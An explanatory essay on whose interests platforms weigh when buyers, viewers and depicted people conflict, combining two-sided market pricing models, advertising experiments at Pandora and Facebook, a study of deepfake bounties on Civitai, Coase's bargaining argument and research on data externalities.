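# Whose Intent a Platform Should Serve When Buyers, Viewers and Depicted People Conflict

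## Buyers, viewers and depicted people: the three parties and an example

A platform is a business that earns money by bringing different groups together. Newspapers did this long before the internet, and video sites, search engines and AI-image sites do it now. Whoever runs a platform decides what each group pays, what appears first and what the rules forbid, and almost any decision suits some people better than others. Some of the people these decisions affect never deal with the platform. A woman whose face appears in an AI-generated picture may have no account on the site that hosts it and may not know the picture exists. When her wishes conflict with those of the person who paid for the picture or the people who want to look at it, someone has to decide whose wishes count, and software now makes part of that decision.

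### Sides and outsiders

A *side* is a group that joins a platform and whose participation the platform needs. A local newspaper has two sides, readers and advertisers. Readers want news, advertisers want readers, and the paper cannot last long if either group leaves. The advertisers are *buyers*, people who pay to have content made or shown. The readers correspond to an online platform's *viewers*, people who use the platform to see content, whether or not they pay.

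Each additional reader makes a page of newspaper advertising slightly more valuable to the shop that buys it, while an extra page of advertising makes the newspaper slightly more tedious to read. Economists call this a *cross-side externality*, meaning the effect that one more participant on one side has on participants on another.

An *externality* in general is a cost or benefit that falls on someone whose interests the decision-maker does not count. Suppose the paper prints a photograph of a man leaving a courthouse. He was a witness, but his neighbours take him for the accused. Readers like the picture, advertisers reach their readers, the publisher makes money, and the man bears a cost that appears in nobody's accounts. He is an *outsider*, someone who takes no part in the transaction that affects him, and because people can recognise him he is also a *depicted person*. (Externalities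 can be pleasant. Residents who never buy the paper still gain if its reporters keep the town council honest.)

The publisher has a business reason to notice when advertisements annoy readers, since annoyed readers leave and advertisers follow them. The man outside the courthouse has no such influence. Even if he subscribes, cancelling will not change what the paper prints. These terms name roles, so one person can fill several. For example, a subscriber who finds her own face on page three is both a viewer of the paper and an outsider to the sale of that picture.

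An *objective* is the quantity that people build a platform or an AI system to increase, such as profit, clicks or copies sold. If a picture editor must choose whichever photograph sells the most copies, the witness's embarrassment matters only to the extent that it affects sales. A *principal* is the person or body whose instructions or aims an AI system should act on. Similarly, an editor who sends out a freelance photographer is the photographer's principal, and the photographer follows the editor's wishes, whatever the people being photographed would prefer.

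### Whose intent an aligned system follows

In AI research, *alignment* is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) gives it a deliberately narrow definition, under which an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano also calls this property *intent alignment*, for example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

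The definition concerns motive, so an aligned assistant can still make mistakes. Christiano imagines an assistant that buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H really prefers oranges. That assistant is still aligned, as is one that causes a bad side effect without realising that H would object. The definition considers only H's objections, so if a side effect hurts a stranger, and H knows this and does not mind, the assistant can still be aligned.

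Christiano deliberately left out the problem of working out what is right, because he judged that the problems a broader definition would bring in were much less urgent and probably needed quite different techniques. That is a defensible way to divide up research, but it leaves open who H should be. An image generator that draws exactly what a paying customer asks for is intent-aligned with the customer. One that refuses because the picture would scare off advertisers may be intent-aligned with the company that runs it. Both fit the definition, which gives no reason to prefer either.

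Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system is *directly aligned* when its goals are consistent with those of its operator, whatever externalities it imposes on others. It is *socially aligned* when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one example, a developer named Ted wants a hiring program free of racial bias but gets a biased one, because the program picks up on names and addresses that correlate with race. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted did not get what he wanted. In another, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and continues anyway. This is a failure of social alignment, and better engineering in pursuit of Mark's goal would not fix it, because the system already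 works as he intended.

Commercial AI systems often have several principals at once, meaning parties whose instructions carry weight. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, lists three kinds: Anthropic itself, the businesses and individuals who build products on Claude, and the users who talk to it. It distinguishes principals from third parties, who give no instructions but whose interests Claude should still consider. When Claude translates a conversation, for example, the person who asked for the translation is a principal and the other speaker is a third party. A depicted person is usually even further removed, because she is not in the conversation.

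### The bounty market on Civitai

Civitai is a website where people share AI models that generate images. In late 2023 it introduced *bounties*, in which a user publicly requests something, such as a style or a particular person, and offers a reward in Buzz, the site's virtual currency. Other members submit entries and the best one wins the reward, according to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* (2023). Users can buy Buzz with money. The kind used for bounties can also be converted back into cash, according to Civitai's *Blue Buzz Adjustments*, while viewers who watch advertisements earn a second kind that they can't transfer or cash out.

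A team at Indiana University collected all 4,847 publicly available bounties from a 14-month period that ended in January 2025. Most of the requests, 2,984, were for a LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that steers an image model towards something its developers never trained it to produce, such as a specific person's face. Another 1,475 were for images. The difference matters for anyone depicted, because other people can download a shared LoRA and make as many pictures as they like. Bounties are only one source of such files. A study led by Will Hawkins, described in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants tuned to imitate identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022.

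The Indiana team sorted the bounties by starting with Civitai's own labels, which already marked 43% as explicit. They gave the titles, descriptions and images of the rest to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and instructed it to look first for realistic depictions of real people, then for explicit content, and then for some other theme. They used a separate prompt to find real people among the requests Civitai had marked explicit. A human annotator then checked every request the model flagged as a *deepfake*, meaning synthetic media that shows an identifiable real person. This check could catch false alarms but not deepfakes the model had missed. On a test sample, the model's deepfake labels agreed perfectly with the annotator's, though the sample held only 12 deepfakes. The team used a single annotator to limit how many people had to look at graphic material, so there are no second annotator's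 labels to compare.

The annotator confirmed 323 requests for a real person's likeness, about 7% of the total.

| | Non-explicit | Explicit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for a real person's likeness | 299 | 24 | 323 |
| Targeting women | 266 | 23 | 289 |
| Targeting men | 30 | 1 | 31 |
| Share displaying Civitai's notice about real people | 85.6% | 58.3% | |

(The three requests missing from the middle rows targeted a non-binary person, or several or unspecified people.)

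Actors and actresses were by far the largest group of targets, followed by influencers, adult performers, artists and models, but 404 Media also found at least one bounty on a private person with no significant public presence online. An Instagram influencer targeted by another bounty told the outlet, "I don't know what measures I could take".

The study found only 24 explicit deepfake requests in more than a year, which is probably an undercount because Civitai's rules prohibited explicit deepfakes and so gave people a good reason not to ask for them in writing. The study also covers only requests, not what makers delivered or how requesters used it, so its figures are a fair guide to what people would openly ask for but a poor measure of the harm that followed. Someone could request a LoRA of an actress for innocent portraits and then use it to make pornography. Others of the 299 non-explicit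 requests may have led only to flattering pictures of film stars.

Explicit bounties of all kinds paid $6.00 on average and non-explicit ones $5.30, with wide variation in both groups. The totals over the whole period were roughly $13,800 and $13,500, respectively. Both are lower bounds, since comments under the bounties suggest that some requesters paid additional entrants outside the official system. Only about 1% of explicit bounties were for content depicting a real person, so the $6.00 average should not be read as the price of a deepfake. Explicit bounties made up 48% of all bounties, and by September 2024 they were more than half of each week's new ones.

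Civitai had rules for real people. On some bounties it displayed a notice that only non-explicit, non-commercial images of the person were allowed, with a way for that person or a legal representative to request removal. The notice was missing more often from explicit requests, where it mattered more, and 10 of those 24 requests lacked it (see table). With so few cases the exact percentage means little, but ten explicit requests without a warning is a plain failure of enforcement. In August 2024 Civitai banned bounties for real people altogether, though some were still on the site when the Indiana team wrote up its results. In May 2025 the company extended the ban to the whole site, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation, as reported in 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

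Consent also came up in four bounties. In three, the requesters claimed to be the person they wanted imitated. In the fourth, other users questioned the ethics of the request, and the requester replied that it was acceptable because the example photographs showed his wife. The photographs may have shown his wife, but nobody on the site could easily check, and the bounty system gave the woman in them no way to confirm it.

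### Who pays, who earns and who is missing

In a bounty for a real person's likeness, the requester is the buyer and pays. The maker of the winning entry earns Buzz, a currency that people buy with real money, and can cash it out. Civitai gains a busier market in Buzz. Viewers may get new images and files to download, often for free. Requesters, makers and viewers all use the site, and Civitai needs at least some of each to stay. The deal requires the depicted person's likeness, but she neither pays nor earns anything and has not agreed to it. The notice offers her a way to object, but it is on the bounty page, where she will see it only if she already knows to look.

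This arrangement raises three questions that need separate answers. The first is how a platform weighs buyers' interests against viewers', for instance when content that buyers will pay for drives viewers away. A platform could balance those interests perfectly and still give the depicted person no weight, so the second question is why it would ignore harm to outsiders, even when its written rules forbid that harm. The third is whether consent rules, lawsuits, legal duties or pressure from payment processors can make a platform take the depicted person into account.

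## How prices and platform rules weigh buyers against viewers

Newspapers usually charge readers less than the paper costs to produce, and advertisers make up the difference. Rochet and Tirole (2003), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, found similarly lopsided pricing in many industries. Shopping malls give shoppers free parking and make their money from the shops. Console makers accept losses on players and collect royalties from game developers, while makers of PC operating systems do the reverse and earn their money from users.

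Each of these businesses chooses both a total charge and a *price structure*, which is how it splits that total between the sides. The split matters only if the sides can't undo it by paying each other. Rochet and Tirole (2004), in *Two-Sided Markets*, contrast this with value-added tax, where it makes no difference whether the law collects the tax from the shop or the customer, because the shop adjusts its price to match. A newspaper's readers and advertisers have no such price between them. If the publisher adds 10 cents to the cover price and cuts its advertising rates by the same total, advertisers won't refund the 10 cents to readers, and some readers will stop buying the paper.

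### Deriving a side's price

Suppose a company with no close rivals runs a video site with *V* viewers and *A* advertisers. Each viewer costs *c* to serve, and each advertiser gains *b* when one more viewer joins. The company charges every viewer the same price, *p*, and every advertiser the same fee.

When a viewer joins, each advertiser gains *b*, so the company can raise each advertiser's fee by *b* without losing any of them. Across *A* advertisers, this brings in *bA*. If serving the viewer costs *c*, her net cost to the company is *c* − *bA*, which may well be negative.

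Now let the company raise the viewer price by one small unit. It collects one more unit from each of its *V* viewers. It also loses some of them, say *s*, and with each one it loses a profit of *p* − (*c* − *bA*). As long as the gain is larger than the loss, the company should keep raising the price. At the best price the two are equal:

*V* = *s* × [*p* − (*c* − *bA*)]

Rearranging gives

*p* = *c* − *bA* + *V*/*s*

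The price for each side equals the cost of serving one of its members, minus the value that member brings to the other side, plus a mark-up. The mark-up for viewers, *V*/*s*, is large when few of them would leave over a higher price.

This condition comes from Armstrong's *Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, which assumes that everyone on a side places the same value on the other side and that people differ only in how much they like the platform itself. The same steps give the price for advertisers, which subtracts the value an extra advertiser brings to viewers. If viewers dislike advertisements, that value is negative, so the advertiser's fee rises.

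Rochet and Tirole's 2003 model follows the same logic as the video site, but its platform charges for each transaction because they had payment cards in mind. Cardholders and merchants differ in how much they gain from each transaction. The number of transactions is the share of cardholders who want to pay by card multiplied by the share of merchants who accept cards. When a merchant drops out of a transaction, the company also loses what the cardholder would have paid. The net cost of serving the merchant is therefore the cost of the transaction minus the cardholder's fee, and the merchant's price is that net cost plus a mark-up.

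The prices a platform charges advertisers and viewers tend to move in opposite directions. If advertisers become willing to pay more, each viewer is worth more to the platform, so it lowers the viewer price to attract more viewers. Jullien, Pavan and Rysman (2021), in *Two-sided Markets, Pricing, and Network Effects*, call this the seesaw effect and review empirical papers that support it in various industries.

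Competition between platforms often changes the mark-up on only one side. If each viewer uses a single site while advertisers will buy space on all of them, each site controls the only route to its own viewers. It can then charge advertisers a monopoly price, but it must compete for viewers. Peitz (2024), in *The Economic Theory of Two-Sided Platforms*, notes that this can push the viewer price below cost, although viewers don't always pay less than they would if advertisers also had to pick a single site.

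### A worked example

Let the number of viewers be 100 minus 10 times the price. Each viewer costs 2 to serve and brings in 8 from advertisers. For simplicity, viewers don't mind the advertisements, and each viewer is worth exactly 8 to advertisers.

At a price of *p*, the company earns *p* − 2 + 8, or *p* + 6, on each viewer. Its profit is (*p* + 6) × (100 − 10*p*), which is highest when *p* is 2. The site then has 80 viewers and earns 8 on each, for a profit of 640. The formula gives the same price. The site loses ten viewers for each one-unit rise in price, so the mark-up is 80/10, or 8, and the price is 2 − 8 + 8 = 2.

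Viewers gain too, because most of them would have paid more than 2. Their *surplus*, the most they would have paid minus what they did pay, ranges from 8 for the keenest viewer to 0 for the last one to join. It averages 4 and totals 320, bringing the total value the site creates to 960.

Maximising that total means adding viewers as long as the amount the next one would pay, plus the 8 from advertisers, covers the cost of 2. The price would therefore fall to minus 6, so the site would pay 160 people 6 each to watch. The company would break even, and total value would rise to 1,280. This efficient price includes the cost and the advertising revenue but no mark-up.

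A price of minus 6 shouldn't be taken too literally, because people who come for the money might leave a video running in an empty room, and advertisers would not pay 8 for that. But on these assumptions, the profit-making site still charges viewers too much, even though it charges them no more than it costs to serve them.

### The marginal viewer and the average viewer

So far we have assumed that all viewers feel the same way about advertisements. In practice some people hate them and others barely notice them, and a company that charges everyone the same price has little reason to treat these people equally.

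Suppose a newspaper has 80 readers. Sixty are loyal: they would pay much more for the paper than they do now, and each would pay 3 to avoid an extra page of advertising. The other 20 are casual readers who are close to cancelling, and each would pay only 1 to avoid the page. An advertiser offers 100 for it.

To keep the casual readers, the publisher has to cut the price by 1. It can't tell the two groups apart, so it cuts the price for all 80 readers and gives up 80 in revenue. The advertiser pays 100 for the page, so the publisher prints it and makes 20. But the readers' annoyance adds up to 200 (60 × 3, plus 20 × 1), twice what the advertiser paid. The publisher can ignore most of the loyal readers' annoyance because they stay even though they are worse off.

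*A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms* (Weyl, 2009) makes the general point that a platform that maximises profit responds to its *marginal* participants, those close to leaving, because only their reactions limit what it can charge. One that maximised welfare would respond to the *average* participant, because everyone's gains and losses matter. Weyl calls this gap a Spence distortion, after Michael Spence, who found the same problem in how monopolists choose product quality. It adds to the distortion from the ordinary mark-up.

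The gap can lead a platform to bring in too many advertisers or merchants, or too few. In Weyl's newspaper story, loyal readers dislike advertising more than casual ones do, so the paper may carry too much of it. A publisher with market power over advertisers charges them more and prints fewer advertisements, which partly corrects the excess. In his American Express story, the most loyal cardholders place the most value on being able to use the card, so the company does too little to sign up merchants. Weyl says he has no data for either story, and he cites research suggesting that newspaper readers may not dislike advertising at all. Whether a real platform neglects its viewers' annoyance depends on which viewers are close to leaving, and theory can't determine that.

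In *A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms*, a comment on the published article, Tan and Wright (2018) showed that Weyl had misstated the comparison between profit-making and efficient prices. The mark-up and the Spence distortion describe the company's incentives at the margin, but the total gap in prices can be very different. This is because an efficient platform would usually have different numbers of viewers and advertisers, which changes how much each is worth to the other. Subtracting the two distortions from a real site's price therefore won't reliably give the efficient price. The video site avoids this problem because a viewer there is always worth 8. The correction does not affect the point about whom a profit-maker attends to.

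### When the viewer price cannot go below zero

As advertising becomes more valuable, the price that a company would like to charge viewers falls, but it usually stops at zero, and few websites pay people to visit. Peitz considers this limit highly relevant to media that depend on advertising, including social networks. The table shows what happens to the video site as advertising revenue per viewer rises from 8 to 16.

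| Advertising revenue per viewer | Viewer price | Viewers | Profit | Viewers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
| 12 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 16, if the site can pay viewers | −2 | 120 | 1,440 | 720 |
| 16, if it cannot | 0 | 100 | 1,400 | 500 |

Between 8 and 12, viewers share in the growth of advertising through a lower price. Above 12, the whole increase goes to the company.

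The floor also changes how the company designs the site. A feature such as a video that starts playing by itself might bring in 2 more from advertisers per viewer but make the site worth 1 less to each viewer. If the site charges 2, it can lower the price by 1, keep the same audience and earn 1 more per viewer. It would lower the price further, to 0.50. The audience would then grow to 85, profit would rise from 640 to 722.50, and viewers' surplus would rise from 320 to 361.25. Because the company has to compensate viewers to keep them, it adopts such a feature only if advertisers gain more than viewers lose.

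If the site stuck at a price of zero adds the same feature, it cannot offer viewers a discount to make up for the annoyance. Ten viewers leave, and the company earns 16 in advertising revenue on each of the remaining 90, so its profit rises from 1,400 to 1,440. Viewers' surplus falls from 500 to 405. Viewers lose 95 while the company gains only 40, but the company still adopts the feature because it doesn't have to compensate the 90 who stay. In this sense, free, advertising-funded platforms favour advertisers.

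The site still has a reason to keep its viewers, since each one is now worth 14 in profit. If the feature brought in only 1.50 per viewer, the site that can't move its viewer price from zero would turn it down, while the site that can adjust its price would accept it. A company that can't pay viewers in cash has a strong reason to attract them in other ways, such as better videos or free storage. It still does less for viewers than would be efficient, because it counts only the people who would leave.

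### How much advertising to show

On a free service, advertisements are a kind of price. In Simon Anderson and Stephen Coate's 2005 model of broadcasting, as Weyl describes it, a station can't freely set a price for viewers and chooses the amount of advertising directly. Advertisers differ in how much they gain from reaching a viewer. All viewers dislike advertisements equally but differ in how much they enjoy the programmes.

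Such a station can show too many advertisements or too few. Take the same 100 potential viewers, ignore the cost of serving them, and let each advertising slot annoy each viewer by 1, so that every slot drives away 10 people. If there are plenty of advertisers who will each pay 1 per viewer, the station earns the most by running five slots for an audience of 50. That brings in 250 and leaves viewers with a surplus of 125. Without any advertisements, viewers would have had 500. Advertisers gain no more from each slot than it costs the viewers who remain, so driving the others away is pure waste. (Somebody would still have to pay for the programmes.)

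Now suppose there are only two advertisers. One gains 5 from each viewer it reaches and the other gains 2. If the station sells both slots at a single rate, it can charge only 2 per viewer for each, which brings in 320 from 80 viewers. If it sells one slot at 5 per viewer, it earns 450 from 90 viewers, so it turns the second advertiser away. Total value is then 855, whereas two slots would have produced 880. The station keeps advertising scarce to keep the rate high, and viewers happen to benefit.

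Many services now let people choose between a plan with advertisements and one without. Netflix's plan with advertisements reaches more than 250 million viewers a month, according to *Screening with advertisements* (Paramahamsa, 2026). The paper works out when offering both plans earns the most. In its opening example (with the numbers multiplied by ten here), one customer values a service at 5 and would pay 2 to avoid advertisements. Another values it at 10 and would pay 6 to avoid them. An advertiser pays 1 for each person it reaches. The company earns the most, an average of 6.50 per customer, by selling a plan with advertisements for 3 and one without for 9. Selling only the plan without advertisements earns an average of 5, and selling only the plan with them earns 4.

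In this example, advertisements bother the first customer by 2 and bring in only 1. The company still gains by showing them because they make the cheap plan unpleasant enough that the second customer pays 9 to escape it. If advertisers paid more than 6 per person, the company would drop the expensive plan and show advertisements to everyone. An ad-free option therefore helps viewers show how much they dislike advertising, but it also gives the company a reason to keep the free or cheap version annoying.

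### Whom to let in and what to show

Platforms also decide who may sell or advertise. Rochet and Tirole's 2004 overview compares them to a licensing authority. Supermarkets don't simply auction shelf space to the highest bidder, nightclubs turn away rowdy guests, and media companies reject advertisements that would offend their audience. In each case the business gives up a fee on one side because the other side would otherwise pay less or leave.

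How strict a platform is depends on where it earns its money. Rochet and Tirole compare platforms with a firm that deals only with sellers, such as a patent owner who licenses manufacturers. That firm wants its licensees to be as profitable as possible, so it grants few licences and lets them charge what they like. A platform that also earns money from buyers has reason to admit more sellers, let them compete, and sometimes cap their prices. The firm that deals only with sellers also has no reason to be selective about their quality, at least in the short run, before reputation matters.

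As with newspapers, we should expect a platform to reject a seller when it would lose more from viewers who are close to leaving than it would earn from the seller's fee. Civitai would then ban a type of bounty once it drove away enough users or advertisers, but the distress of a person shown in the picture, who is neither, would not count.

The weights can also be written directly into the platform's objective. Hoxha (2026), in *Targeted Advertising Platforms*, models a shopping platform where merchants pool their customer lists and the platform decides whose advertisement each customer sees. The platform maximises a weighted sum of its own revenue, the merchants' surplus and the number of clicks from customers. Even with all the weight on revenue, it has to leave merchants at least as well off as they would be advertising to their own customers, or they would not share their lists. Customers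 have no such protection in the model. They count through their clicks, which Hoxha treats as a measure of their welfare on the assumption that product prices are fixed. That may be reasonable for a shop, but it is a weaker assumption on a site where people click on things they later regret.

### What advertising costs viewers in practice

All of this depends on how much viewers dislike advertising, and two very large experiments give different impressions.

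The first experiment ran on Pandora, an internet radio service, between June 2014 and April 2016. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports on almost 35 million listeners. Pandora randomly assigned nine groups, each with 1% of its listeners, to hear three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 advertisements in each break. Another 10% stayed on the usual schedule of four breaks averaging 1.5 advertisements. The heaviest schedule allowed for four times as many advertisements as the lightest, but Pandora often had no suitable advertisement to play and continued the music instead, so listeners on the heaviest schedule heard a little more than twice as many.

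Listeners who heard more advertisements listened for fewer hours and on fewer days, and were less likely to be listening at all by the final month. They cared mainly about the total number of advertisements per hour, with a slight preference for shorter, more frequent breaks. The effect on listening grew slowly, and after 21 months it was three times as large as a month-long experiment would have shown. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which the effect also took over a year to settle. A manager who tested a heavier schedule for a month would conclude that listeners hardly minded, and would probably run more advertisements than was good for the company itself.

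More advertising also led more people to buy Pandora's ad-free subscription. *Older listeners are as likely to pay to avoid ads* (Price, 2018), a summary of an early version of the study, notes that older listeners were as likely to start paying as to stop listening. The new subscribers paid to avoid the ads, but the experiment doesn't measure how much the ads annoyed people who neither subscribed nor stopped listening.

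An experiment at Facebook tried to put a money value on the overall effect of advertisements on users. Since 2013 the company has shown no newsfeed advertisements to a randomly chosen 0.5% of its users, for as long as they have an account. In 2022, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, surveyed 53,083 people in 13 countries, some from this group and some who saw advertisements as usual. They offered each person a single amount between $5 and $100 to stop using Facebook for a month, and said that some of those who accepted would really be paid. 113 people stayed off Facebook for the month and were paid.

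If advertisements made Facebook much worse, people who saw them should have been willing to leave for less. The team estimated that the median user without advertisements would want $31.95 and the median user with them $31.04. The 91-cent gap is well within what chance could produce. The data fit anything from advertisements being worth $1.25 a month to the median user to their costing her $3.06. (The paper prints this range with the signs reversed, which doesn't match its own medians.)

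The authors describe this as a fairly precise finding of no effect, and it is precise relative to a value of about $31. It is less precise relative to advertising revenue. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $3.18 a month, which is coincidentally what Facebook earned per user per month worldwide in early 2022. If advertisements had cost the median user as much as they earned the company, the study would have missed the effect about one time in five. In the United States and Canada, where Facebook earned $16.10 per user, a cost of $3 would be a much smaller share of the revenue.

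The results of the two experiments differ more on value than on behaviour. On Facebook, too, people who saw advertisements spent less time on the site, by 9.4%, a difference far too large to be chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard the cash offers as the better guide to welfare and suggest several reasons for the drop in time. For example, advertisements may send people to other sites or take the place of more absorbing posts. Spending less time on Facebook need not make anyone worse off. However, four of the seven authors worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and a fifth had worked there during the research. The Pandora study also had an author from the company, and its agreement with Pandora ruled out discussing what the results meant for Pandora's policies.

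Differences in format probably explain part of the disagreement. An advertisement on Pandora stops the music, while people can scroll past one on Facebook. Facebook also takes into account how likely each person is to engage with an advertisement. Goli and colleagues cite other studies with conflicting results. In one, for example, a television channel might have gained 25% more viewers by cutting advertising time by 10%. In another, people used a search engine more when its advertisements were more prominent.

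The studies also measure different people. Pandora's lost listening hours and new subscriptions show how listeners close to leaving or paying react, which is what a profit-making company needs to know. Facebook's figure is a median, so it would barely change if a tenth of users hated advertisements and the rest didn't care. The efficient amount of advertising depends on the average cost to all viewers, including those who are very annoyed but stay, and neither experiment measured that average. On this evidence, newsfeed advertisements probably cost the typical Facebook user no more than about $3 a month, while advertisements that interrupt music drive some listeners away and lead others to pay to avoid them.

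## Why harm to outsiders stays out of the price

A platform has to make everyone who joins at least as well off as they would be without it, which economists call a *participation constraint*. So the video site had to compensate viewers who were close to leaving or lose the profit it earned on them. The company *internalises* their loss, meaning it bears the cost and so takes it into account.

Someone who appears in a video without having agreed to it has no participation constraint to protect her. She pays no price that the company could lower to compensate her, and the company earns nothing from her, so it can make her much worse off without any change in its revenue.

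### Adding outsiders to the example

The video site in the earlier example charged viewers 2 and attracted 80 of them. The company gained 640 and the viewers gained 320, for a total of 960. Suppose that each viewer also causes harm worth *h* to people outside the site, perhaps because the videos ridicule real people and a larger audience makes the ridicule worse. The company's profit at price *p* is still (*p* + 6) × (100 − 10*p*), which doesn't depend on *h*, so the most profitable price is still 2 however large *h* is.

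The efficient price does depend on *h*. It was −6 without the harm and rises to *h* − 6 with it, because the harm adds *h* to the cost of each viewer.

| Harm per viewer (*h*) | Total harm at the actual price of 2 | Gains minus harm | Efficient price | Efficient number of viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 960 | −6 | 160 |
| 4 | 320 | 640 | −2 | 120 |
| 8 | 640 | 320 | 2 | 80 |
| 12 | 960 | 0 | 6 | 40 |
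| 20 | 1,600 | −640 | 14, which nobody would pay | 0 |

When *h* is 8, the company charges the right price only because its profit mark-up, also 8, happens to equal the harm it ignores. If the harm is smaller, the site has too few viewers, and if it is larger, the site has too many. At 12 the total harm equals the total gains, although a site half the size would still be worth having. Once *h* reaches 16, even the keenest viewer, who would pay 10, no longer adds a net gain. At 20 the total harm is 1,600 and the site should close, but the company still earns 640.

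Competition can make this worse. Suppose *h* is 8 and the threat of a rival forces the price down to zero, which brings in 20 more viewers. Viewers gain 180 and the company loses 40, but outsiders lose another 160, so the total falls by 20.

The company will also turn down cheap ways of preventing the harm. Suppose checking that everyone in a video had agreed to appear would prevent all of the harm and cost 0.50 per viewer. With *h* at 8, the check would prevent harm of 640 and reduce the company's profit by about 39, but a company that cares only about profit would still not do it.

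If the person in the video is also a viewer and cancels, the company loses at most the 8 it earns from her.

### Why victims and platforms don't bargain

If outsiders lose 1,600 and the company earns only 640, they could in principle pay it to close. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) works through such bargains using the example of a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's farm and eat the crops.

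In his example, the third steer in the herd destroys $3 worth of crops a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, keeping that steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the steer, so he gives up $3 by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth at least $3 more to him than his other costs. The herd is therefore the same size under either rule, though the law changes who pays whom.

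Coase also objected to describing such cases as one person simply injuring another, because protecting the crops harms the cattle-raiser. He thought the question was which harm is more serious. The table above likewise weighs a viewer's enjoyment of a video against the distress of the person in it. Many people would reject that comparison for a fake nude, because they think the wish to see one deserves no weight. On their view, the efficient price is too low even when the company must account for the full harm.

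The bargain between the neighbours works because Coase assumed that bargaining costs nothing, an assumption he called very unrealistic. Economists later turned his argument into a theorem and named it after him. Medema (2020) explains in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* that Coase hadn't meant to offer a theorem, and that costless bargaining was little more than a convenient fiction for exposing the faults of earlier theory. In a real bargain, people have to find each other, say what they want, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Coase thought that when factory smoke affects a vast number of people, these costs may be so high that government regulation does better. But he warned that regulation has costs too, and that sometimes it is best to do nothing.

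A depicted person is in a worse position than the factory's neighbours, who can at least see the smoke. She may not know that the picture exists, and the platform may not know who she is, so neither can start negotiating. By the time she finds out, other people may have copied the picture, and an agreement with the platform will help her much less.

The victims of a site are also scattered. Suppose the harm of 1,600 falls on 1,600 people who lose 1 each. They could match the company's profit by paying 0.40 each, but each would do better to let the others pay. Even if they could all be found, somebody would have to organise them.

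Coase's farmer has only one neighbour with cattle, whereas a depicted person has to worry about anyone with image-generating software. A woman who found a Civitai bounty for her own likeness would probably pay more than the few dollars on offer to stop it, but her payment would not bind the next requester and might encourage him. Coase noticed that the cattle-raiser might likewise enlarge his herd to get a bigger payment, but he thought this manoeuvring before a deal would not change the final result. That is reasonable for two neighbours who can reach a lasting agreement, but much less so for a series of anonymous strangers.

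The farmer can also put up a fence, which in the example costs $9 a year. He would never pay the cattle-raiser more than that, and he can protect himself if the negotiations fail. People can't protect their faces the same way, because they show them whenever they leave home, and an actress can hardly do her job without being photographed. Merchants on the shopping platform described earlier could insist on a share of the gains because they could withhold their customer lists, but someone who wants to make a deepfake usually already has all the photographs he needs.

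### Data that reveal other people

Deals often harm people who didn't agree to them, and economists have studied this in several markets unrelated to deepfakes. Personal data is the closest parallel. *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities* (Choi, Jeon and Kim, 2019) cites research by MIT students who predicted men's sexual orientation from their Facebook friends. Gay men had proportionally more gay friends, so what a man's friends shared could reveal his orientation even if he kept it private.

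Choi and colleagues model a company with no rivals that sells content and collects data about its customers. It needs their consent, and they understand exactly what they are agreeing to. It still collects too much. Each customer considers what sharing does to her own privacy but ignores what it reveals about everyone else. And because the company can already infer a good deal about people who refuse, refusing protects them less, so it needs to offer them less to agree. (If the spillovers are mostly beneficial, the model gives the opposite result, and people share too little.)

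*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how far the price of data can fall below the harm from sharing it. In its simplest example, a platform values full information about each of two users at 1. The first user values her privacy at 0.5 and the second at 5, and the two are so similar that data about one reveal almost everything about the other.

The first user sells because the platform will pay more than her privacy is worth to her. Her data also reveal the second user, who then has almost no privacy left to protect and will sell for almost nothing. The second user's data reveal the first user in turn, so the first user's price also falls to about zero. The platform gains 2 and pays almost nothing, while the users lose privacy worth 5.5 to them.

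Acemoglu and colleagues wrote the paper partly to dispute the claim that people who readily give away their data don't care about privacy. Someone looking only at the prices here would wrongly conclude that about both users. In the paper's model, the damage comes largely from differences in how much people value privacy. The market works efficiently if everyone places the same very low or very high value on it. The worst results come when people who care little about privacy reveal information about people who care a lot. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse.

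This also limits what consent can do. An opt-in rule protects the person who consents, and Choi and colleagues find that it may achieve little if the company can offer a discount to those who agree. Requiring the company to charge everyone the same price helps, but when the spillovers are strong enough, they suggest banning the collection of some kinds of data. Acemoglu and colleagues propose instead that an intermediary remove whatever one user's data reveal about others before the platform sees them. Blurring bystanders in a photograph is a crude version of this, but it doesn't work when the buyer wants a picture of the bystander.

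### Fees that reach people who don't use the service

A second kind of cost passes through prices. *Price Coherence and Excessive Intermediation* (Edelman and Wright, 2015) models an intermediary, such as a card company, that gives buyers some benefit and forbids sellers to charge its users more. In this model, retail prices rise and too many people use the intermediary.

Suppose an item costs 100 when everybody pays cash. A card company charges the shop 3 per sale, spends 2 of that on processing the payment and gives the buyer the remaining 1 as a reward. Buyers also value the convenience of the card at 0.50. If the shop could add the fee to card users' price, they would pay 3 more for benefits worth 1.50, so nobody would use the card.

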